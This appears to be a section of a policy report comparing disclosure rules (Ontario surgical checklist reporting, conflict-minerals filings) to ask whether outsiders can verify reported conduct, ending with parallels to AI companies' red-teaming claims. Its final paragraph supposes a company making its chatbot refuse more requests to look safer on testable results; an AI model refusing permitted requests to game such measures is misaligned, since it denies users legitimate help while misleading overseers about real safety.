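The easiest way for a company to improve a description of its procedures is to rewrite it, but if it must publish an emissions figure that outsiders verify, the easiest way to improve the figure may be to emit less. The company can't leave the figure out in a bad year, and readers can compare it with the previous year's. Without verification, the company can choose a more favourable estimate instead, as American plants could.

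### Surgical checklists in Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to publicly report the share of operations in which they used a surgical checklist. A study published in 2009 had found that after hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist, the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

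Reported compliance across the province was 92% in April to June 2010 and never fell below 98% after that. In the first half of 2013, almost all large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. A hospital coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, checked whether patients did better after hospitals introduced the checklist. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared three months of operations before the checklist with three months after it, leaving out the three months on either side of its introduction. They took the outcomes from health records kept for other purposes, not from the compliance reports.

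| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |

These rates are adjusted for differences between patients. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications, and three had significantly more.

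Urbach and colleagues argue that their study, with more than 200,000 operations, was large enough to detect an effect as big as those in earlier studies, which together suggested a 43% fall in deaths. They are right, because the 95% interval around their estimate of a 9% fall in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. But the study can't rule out a smaller benefit. Reliably detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% would take roughly 290,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as they had. A real fall of that size would have saved about 64 lives in three months.

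Others argued that the hospitals didn't use the checklist properly. Lucian Leape of Harvard made this point in an editorial accompanying the study, which The Hospitalist quotes in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The letters in Robblee, Weiser and colleagues (2014), *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, took up his point about how diligently teams use the checklist. Several of the correspondents had worked on the 2009 study, so they had a reason to defend the checklist, but other evidence supports their view. At a Dutch hospital that made a checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Ontario also didn't require formal team training, which had accompanied the checklist in several of the successful studies.

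If the critics are right, the compliance figures badly misled the public. Suppose that using the checklist properly cuts deaths by 43% and that using it any other way has no effect. A 9% fall in deaths would then mean that teams used it properly in about a fifth of operations. Even a 20% fall, the largest within the interval, would mean that they did so in less than half.

Alternatively, hospitals may have reported accurately, but the checklist may do less than people thought. Urbach and colleagues point out that staff in the earlier studies knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, the 2009 improvement occurred even though staff did not fully follow every item, and people have debated whether the checklist or a change in the hospitals' culture caused it.

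The reporting requirement probably changed conduct, at least formally. Hospitals across the province adopted checklists, and 37 of the 101 started in April 2010, when the period covered by the first public figures began. The figures could not show whether surgical teams stopped to talk through the risks or ticked the boxes afterwards.

This is the closest test of a reported process against an outcome, because the hospitals published figures on the process and researchers could obtain the outcomes independently. An AI company that says it red-teams every major model makes much the same kind of claim as a hospital that reports 100% compliance.

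### Minerals from eastern Congo

The Dodd-Frank Act also required reports on "conflict minerals", meaning tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo make money from mining and trading them. Since 2014, listed companies that need these minerals for their products have had to file a yearly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Congress hoped this would reduce the armed groups' income and promote peace.

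A company has to make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by surveying its suppliers. If it has reason to believe that its minerals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, it must investigate further and describe its due diligence. It doesn't need an independent audit unless it chooses to call its products conflict free. Since 2017, SEC staff have said they won't recommend enforcement against companies that leave out this description, and Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reports that this position still holds.

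Many companies never find out where their minerals came from. In 2014, 67% couldn't tell after the first inquiry whether the minerals might have come from the region. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of its required reports on the rule, gives an estimate for 2023, and GAO (2016) and GAO's review of the 2022 filings give earlier ones:

| Year of filing | Could not determine the origin after the first inquiry | Could not determine it after due diligence |
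|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42% | 67% |
| 2022 | 41% | 53% |
| 2023 | 33% | 62% |

The last column covers only companies that carried out due diligence. The figures come from samples, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points for 2023, so the rise from 53% to 62% may be due to chance.

These admissions are probably honest, because a company gains little by falsely claiming ignorance. A phone maker may be many steps removed from the mine, with smelters and traders in between. The more reassuring reports are harder to trust. In 2023, only 15% of companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not. They may have believed this, but the campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used tracing scheme had let minerals from mines under armed control pass as coming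 from approved mines.

Companies did change their conduct. Nearly all now survey their suppliers, and industry representatives and other experts told GAO that the rule had encouraged better tracing.

GAO compared the parts of eastern Congo that the rule was likely to affect most with other parts, using monthly data from 2004 to 2022, and found no evidence that violence fell. Instead, violence spread around small gold mines. In an average affected territory with such mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month was 43% to 95% higher than before the law.

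Differences between gold and the other minerals may explain this. Tantalum, tin and tungsten leave the mine with rock that helps identify their origin, while gold is easy to melt, carry and smuggle. Much of Congo's gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule doesn't cover. An American diplomatic cable from 2017 reported that tracing had reduced the presence of armed groups around tantalum, tin and tungsten mines but that conflict had not fallen around gold mines. Armed groups may have moved to gold, which was harder to trace. Some miners also lost their jobs, which may have made joining an armed group more attractive.

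The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results. It is still hard to blame one American rule for the war, because neighbouring countries' armies, ethnic tensions and weak government all contribute, and armed groups also live off roadblocks, looting and kidnapping. The M23 armed group captured two provincial capitals in early 2025 and has also taken mining areas such as Rubaya, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Minerals Flow as US Presses Rwanda* (2026). Rubaya produces coltan, the ore of tantalum. The evidence that the rule failed to bring peace is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made things worse.

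Some American politicians now want to repeal the rule. A bill to do so, the U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), reached the full House in March 2026. In June, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to the president, calling the disclosure regime ineffective and asking that the requirements be ended, or at least revised or waived.

### Does it help if outsiders can measure the result?

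| | Were the reports accurate? | Did conduct change? | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | Doubtful for some chemicals | Probably, but perhaps by less than plants reported | Not always as much as the reports suggested |
| British carbon emissions | Not tested for annual reports; the register is verified | Yes, by about 8% | Very slightly |
| Ontario checklists | Doubtful, if "use" means proper use | Yes on paper, unclear in the operating room | No significant fall |
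| Conflict minerals | Often honest about not knowing; reassuring claims are hard to check | Yes, more inquiries and tracing | No |

The pattern fits the claim that disclosure works best when outsiders can measure what companies report. Conduct changed most clearly where companies reported verified tonnes of carbon. Results were worst where readers had to take a company's word about a procedure or where the company itself didn't know the answer.

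Four cases can't prove the claim, because the schemes differ in other ways. A British manufacturer can burn less fuel in its own factory, while a phone maker has little control over a mine in Congo. The British companies were already paying for their emissions, so the disclosure rule strengthened an existing incentive. Researchers can also detect a change more easily with good measurements, so some successes may have gone unnoticed where measurements were poor. That can't fully explain the results in Ontario or Congo, because researchers had independent data on deaths and violence there.

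Comparing the four conflict minerals is fairer, because the same law applied to all of them in the same region. Armed groups seem to have lost ground where minerals were easier to trace, which supports the claim. But the violence appears to have moved to the gold mines, so tracing only some of the minerals may have helped some places at the expense of others.

What outsiders can measure also matters. An observer in the operating room could have checked Ontario's compliance figures by watching whether teams read out every item. Even if the figures were accurate, patients would not have known from them whether surgery had become safer. The ministry could also have required hospitals to publish adjusted death rates, although a small hospital's rate would vary a lot by chance.

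Test results for released models are the AI company claims most like verified emissions, because outsiders can repeat some of those tests. Outsiders can't check how many hours a company spends on red-teaming or what safeguards it has on models it uses only internally. If public pressure applied only to the results that outsiders can repeat, a company could respond by making its chatbot refuse more requests without changing its internal safeguards.
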